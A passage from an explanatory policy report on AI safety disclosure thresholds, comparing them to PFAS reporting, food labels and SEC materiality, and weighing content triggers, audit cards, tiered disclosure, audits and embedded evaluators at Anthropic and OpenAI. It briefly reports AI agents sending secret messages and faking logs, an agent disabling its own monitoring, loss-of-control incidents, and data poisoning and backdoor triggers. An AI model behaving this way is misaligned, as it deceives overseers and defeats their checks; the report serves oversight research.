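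EPA also considered letting suppliers leave out small quantities instead of small concentrations. It decided against this because a factory might receive many small shipments that together exceed the threshold during the year. Small collections of laboratory protocols can add up in the same way.

It is too early to judge the results. ASDWA's *EPA Releases Updated 2023 PFAS TRI Data* (2024), from an association of state drinking water officials, gives 168 reports from 61 facilities for 2023, the last year with the exemption. Reporting nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, before the rule changed, so any later increase may have more than one cause.

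EPA has continued to add PFAS to the inventory, and the number reached 206 in February 2026, according to EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution*. But the agency plans to narrow reporting in a separate programme, where a 2023 rule required manufacturers and importers to report on all the PFAS they had handled since 2011, at an expected cost of nearly $1 billion. National Law Review's *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* reports that EPA plans to exempt concentrations below 0.1%, imported articles and several other categories, and expects this to save 3.4 million hours of work. The change was not final in November 2026.

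Unlike the first programme, the second makes companies reconstruct more than a decade of records, including for chemicals inside finished goods they imported. The cost argument is strongest when records must be reconstructed like this. For AI, the argument supports leniency for old models whose developers kept poor records, but not for new ones, because a developer that knows the rule can record its data during training.

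The chemical comparison has two limits. Pounds of a chemical add up, so EPA can calculate how much a facility has left out, but the number of tokens in a dataset does not measure how much it changes a model. EPA also lowered the threshold only for a list of chemicals that people already had reason to worry about. The PFAS example therefore supports naming small datasets on known dangerous subjects more than it supports naming every small dataset.

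### Zero grams of trans fat

Food labels have a different weakness because small unreported amounts can add up. Under US Food and Drug Administration rules, a product with less than 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving can have "0 g" on its label. Someone who eats five servings with 0.4 grams each has eaten 2 grams of trans fat.

When AI developers round a rare failure down to 0%, readers have no reason to suspect that it ever happens, whereas a missing figure might make them wonder. Food labels that round small amounts down to zero create the same problem, but rounding is easier to defend there because labels are small and shoppers read them quickly. A 200-page system card has room to report "2 cases in 5,000 runs".

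### Patterns across companies

Some dangers may be too rare for any one company to recognise. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments collect incident reports from many developers and users, partly because different models often share weaknesses. An attack that gets past one model's safeguards frequently works on others.

Suppose ten developers each find two unexplained failures in a year, and at each company one of the two happened in the same open-source harness. If a tenth of all runs use this harness, a company with two failures has a 19% chance of finding it in at least one of them by coincidence, so no company has much reason to suspect the harness. A regulator that received all 20 reports would find the harness in ten of them, when chance alone would produce about two and would produce ten or more less than once in 100,000 times. If the rule exempted failures that a company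 had seen only once or twice, the regulator would receive none of these reports.

The regulator could still draw the wrong conclusion if companies counted failures differently or some searched harder than others. This is a good reason to standardise the reports, but not to raise the threshold, because the regulator would then have even less to compare. The companies also wouldn't have to publish anything, because only one organisation needs to see all the reports.

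Low thresholds can also give earlier warning. If developers can measure an ability reliably, readers can follow its growth before it becomes dangerous.

### Who decides what is too small to matter

If developers interpret a reporting threshold for themselves, they can decide which of their own problems are unimportant. Bommasani and colleagues use the oil industry as a warning. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such predictions uncertain or speculative. Several AI companies, by contrast, have published alarming findings about their own models. AI companies also often don't know how dangerous a model is, in which case outsiders couldn't find out from company files either.

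Accountants have argued for decades about whether to use a number or judgement to decide what matters. In the US, many companies and auditors used to treat an accounting error as immaterial, or too small to matter, if it changed a figure such as earnings by less than 5%. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in a speech that some companies deliberately made errors just small enough to stay within the limit. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes his version of their excuse: "It doesn't matter. It's immaterial."

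The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). In its main example, a company's errors inflate its earnings by 4%, and its managers decide not to correct them because nothing is off by more than 5%. The staff rejected this reasoning. A company may start with a percentage, but it must then consider everything else that would make the error important to a reasonable investor. For example, a small error may turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, earn the managers a bonus or conceal a crime. Companies must also consider whether several small errors are important in combination. If managers made an error on purpose, that is evidence that they expected investors to care about it.

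If analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share and it earns $0.98, an error of about 2% in its reported earnings is enough to hide the shortfall. Similarly, a tiny change in a model's test score can matter if it moves the model across a capability threshold or hides that an ability has started to grow faster.

The bulletin gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a formal rule, but experts who spoke to an SEC advisory committee in 2024 thought it had held up well, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*.

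Judgement can also make a threshold more lenient. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) examines companies' responses to 108 letters in which the SEC asked why they had called an error immaterial. In half of the responses, the company admitted that the error had changed its earnings by 23.7% or more in at least one period. Managers often argued that earnings had been unusually low in that period, which makes any error look large as a percentage. Between 17% and 26% of these arguments looked doubtful, but the SEC challenged none of them. Overall, it challenged only about 16% of the responses.

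Managers were now using their judgement to excuse large errors, although the bulletin was meant to stop companies from excusing even small errors that mattered. Some managers were probably right to do so. Acito and colleagues found little sign that managers were hiding facts. These errors were also not typical, because the SEC tends to ask about difficult cases.

AI developers have more freedom than these managers did. A public company needs an outside auditor to approve its accounts, and courts have spent decades working out what a reasonable investor would want to know. Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers, but California's law does not, and no court has decided which results a reasonable reader of a system card would consider important. If California replaced its numerical thresholds with a general duty to report whatever matters, developers would make most of those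 decisions with nobody checking them. California could instead follow the SEC's staff and keep a numerical threshold as the first step, while requiring developers to record why they left out any result below it that could matter for safety.

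## What could reveal what a size threshold hides?

A size threshold lets a developer decide whether to report an item without knowing what the item is. This makes the rule easy to follow, but it also lets the imaginary developer leave its laboratory protocols unnamed and fine-tune its model without a new safety report. Regulators could add other kinds of rules, most of which would still let them keep the size threshold.

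### Triggers based on content

A property-based trigger requires reporting because of what something is or does, whatever its size. For example, a regulator might require developers to name any training dataset that deals mainly with growing or modifying dangerous pathogens. If the imaginary developer's protocols covered such work, it would have to name them. It would also have to name 20 smaller collections from different laboratories, even though each is small enough to omit under the EU's 3% cutoff.

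The EU form already has one trigger of this kind, the rule on naming models whose output a provider used for training. The revoked US executive order combined a property with a size by setting a lower compute threshold for biological models.

Changes to a model and observed behaviours could also trigger reporting. A developer might have to publish new test results whenever it trains a released model further on a listed subject, or whenever a short set of tests shows a gain larger than the measurement error. DeepSeek's reasoning training would have met the second condition, although it took little compute. A single confirmed case of an agent disabling its own monitoring could also be enough to require a report, similar to near-miss reporting.

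A content trigger works better for whole datasets than for single documents. Suppose a filter recognises 99% of dangerous documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a collection of 10 billion web pages, a million of them dangerous, it would flag 990,000 dangerous pages and about 10 million harmless ones. Only about 9% of the flagged pages would be dangerous, and nobody could check them all. In a dataset of pathogen protocols, the same filter would flag nearly everything, so the developer could recognise the dataset from a small sample.

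The main objection is that whoever writes the list of dangerous subjects can include only known dangers. Before 2025, few regulators would have listed programming answers with security flaws, and nobody would have listed number sequences from a model with a preference for owls. Developers could also argue about borderline cases, such as a general microbiology collection with a few chapters on pathogens. The SEC staff's approach to accounting errors might help here. If a developer chose a dataset to improve its model's laboratory skills, that choice is evidence that the dataset matters.

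Publishing the names of the best datasets on dangerous biology would also help someone who wants to train a dangerous model, so some names might have to go only to a regulator.

### A total for everything unnamed

Another option is to keep the cutoff but make developers state how much data falls below it. The imaginary developer might write that it used 45 unnamed public text datasets totaling 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of its public text. Readers would not learn the datasets' names, but they would know whether the developer had left out a small part of its data or most of it.

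In its summary for Astra, OpenAI named Common Crawl as its only large public dataset, so Common Crawl presumably made up more than 3% of the public text. Readers cannot tell how much of that text came from the unnamed datasets, which could account for anywhere from almost none of it to almost 97%.

A total is more useful if the developer divides it by subject. If 250 billion of the 1.4 trillion unnamed tokens were about laboratory biology, an expert would have a reason to ask about them. Twenty small collections would add to that figure just as one large collection would. A developer might object that such figures reveal its data mix, which the European Commission lets it keep secret. Broad bands, such as 10% to 20%, would reveal less.

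Requiring companies to publish totals would also work for tests and incidents. If OpenAI had been required to publish a total and had counted honestly, the public could have learned of the alleged 80 or more loss-of-control incidents without California's lawsuit.

Totals don't reveal important items that are tiny. The 250 documents in the poisoning experiment would go unnoticed in any total, and so would one unusual incident among 80 ordinary ones.

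### "Not tested" and "none found"

A form could also require an entry for every ability or behaviour on a fixed list. The developer would write how often it found the behaviour, how many runs it did without finding it, that it did not test, or that it is withholding the result. In its guidance on software lists, CISA asks for a similar distinction between unknown and withheld details. The imaginary developer would probably write "none found in 500 runs", and a reader could use that to calculate an upper bound on the true rate.

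Outside graders can reveal gaps that developers do not. OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that it had trained them on "diverse datasets", including public information and material from partners, users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the university's transparency index, gave this description zero points for explaining how OpenAI acquires data. Someone who read only the system card might have thought the description was an adequate explanation.

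Explicit entries would also give developers less reason to avoid testing, because a skipped test would no longer look like a test that found nothing. But a developer could still write "not tested" beside every awkward item, and this would change little unless customers or regulators reacted. Explicit entries also can't cover abilities that nobody has thought of.

### Audit cards

The entry "none found" means little unless readers know who looked and how. Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards to record this context, after reviewing 25 earlier papers on evaluation. A card gives the evaluators' expertise and background, what they tested and how, their access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

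For one item on the card, evaluators should state the conditions under which their results stop being valid, such as substantial further training or a change in the system's components. If the evaluators of the imaginary model had written that their biology results would stop being valid after any more training on laboratory work, fine-tuning on that work would have made the results out of date even with 1% of the original compute. The evaluators would then decide what counts as a significant change to the model, instead of using one percentage for every model and every risk.

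Few reports come close to this standard. Of the 20 that Staufer and colleagues scored, 12 gave some information on the evaluators' expertise, but only three did on their background. Average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2, so reporting was inconsistent even within one company. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may be better.

OpenAI similarly recommends that reports on tests by outside organisations specify which claim each test was designed to address. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap* that reports should treat a model's abilities, its resistance to misuse and its developer's openness separately, because a single safety score can hide a weakness in one of them. Their comparison of ten models, which they call exploratory, relies on public documents.

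Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly reports described the work, so a weak test would score well if it was described completely. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests has the same limit.

### Detail for a regulator, a summary for the public

With tiered disclosure, a regulator or auditor receives the full details and the public receives a summary. The EU Code of Practice and SB 53 both work partly this way, and companies have also begun to do it voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Anthropic therefore gives that information to outside evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks.

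This arrangement protects secrets, but readers have to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark every conclusion that depended on this non-public evidence.

A later review shows what an outside reader with private access can add. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that covered the risks of models automating AI research, and METR saw a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then. A one-line statement that the overall risk was low would have left out that possibility. Anthropic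 could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected the findings.

Confidential reporting to a government depends on officials having time to read what they receive. The AI Office's small staff already deals with dozens of companies. If the imaginary developer sent the office a long technical file that named the protocol dataset, the name would help only if a biologist read that page. Outsiders could not catch what the office missed, because they would not have the file.

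### Audits required by law

Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers. These audits could reveal results that a developer withheld despite a rule requiring it to report them, because an auditor can compare the developer's reports with its internal records. A developer also cannot cancel a compulsory audit when it expects a bad result.

An audit is less likely to reveal information that no rule requires, so an auditor's authority to look beyond the rules matters as much as the audit itself. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed the law and its own safety framework, the auditor has no grounds to object over a dataset that neither mentions. The imaginary model is also too small to trigger the Illinois law's audit requirement for its developer.

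### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. According to the wording quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the evaluators are to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company.

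Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld information. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

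Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at that level by reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI first published a set of principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Depending on the task, they can get access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

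| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
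| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publication on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to start them, but also concludes that they fall short of the promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

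Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under its terms it may not publish the results. Such models can already go without a public report under SB 53. Transluce can give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public would depend on that committee to act on a bad result. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which starts in early December.

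Apollo has stronger publication rights in one respect. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. However, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers at least know that a gap exists.

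### What evaluators do not see

An evaluator inside a company may still see only what the company shows it. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees often know about problems that don't appear in any test result, and they are less likely to raise them if their employer will know.

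Some employees may already be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle it.

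The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack also had only six days at OpenAI in total, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Even so, they found the agents' secret messages and faked logs. An investigation with limited access can produce important findings, but it is poor evidence that there is nothing else to find.

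Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged the social ties. Its resources are growing, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The point about authority is stronger. METR could reveal an omitted result without the power to stop a release, but it needs continued access, which a company could withdraw after an embarrassing report. A company would find it harder to escape a legal duty such as the one in Illinois.

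Commercial ties raise a similar doubt. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

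Internal records could be especially valuable for finding rare behaviour. Suppose the imaginary developer gives an evaluator records of a million runs, 200 of which show the unwanted behaviour. An automated monitor that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would flag about 1,160 runs, including 160 real cases. A few people could read those in a week or two. An evaluator who could only run 500 new tests would probably not see the behaviour at all.

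### The imaginary model under other rules

| Feature | Size rule | Alternative | How the alternative could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens of protocols | Below 3%, so the developer need not name them | The developer names them because of their subject, at least to the regulator | The subject is not on the list |
| Fine-tuning with 1% of the compute | Not a new model, and no new public safety report | New tests if the training covers a listed subject or raises test scores | The tests do not cover the ability that changed |
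| Behaviour in 1 of 5,000 runs | Perhaps "0%" in the system card, and no incident report without serious harm | "None found in 500 runs", then regular counts from real use | Nobody recognises the behaviour in the records |

These alternatives help only if some rule covers the model. The imaginary developer has to report in Europe but not in the three American states, where it wouldn't have to fill in even a perfect form unless legislators also changed the compute threshold.

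### Poisoned data

No disclosure duty can reveal poisoned data that the developer does not know about. A content trigger would lead the developer to name a dataset on dangerous biology, but not 250 ordinary-looking web pages that it has no reason to suspect. The developer could honestly write "none found", and an auditor who checked its files would find nothing either. Traits that pass unnoticed from one model to another through generated data create the same problem.

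Testing the finished model is also difficult. If a backdoor's trigger is a phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible phrases, so random testing would almost certainly miss it.

Disclosure can still help after somebody else finds the poisoned pages. If a researcher found the 250 pages in one snapshot of Common Crawl, a developer with a complete bill of materials could check which of its models were trained on that snapshot. The public could check too, but only for models whose training summaries identify the snapshot.
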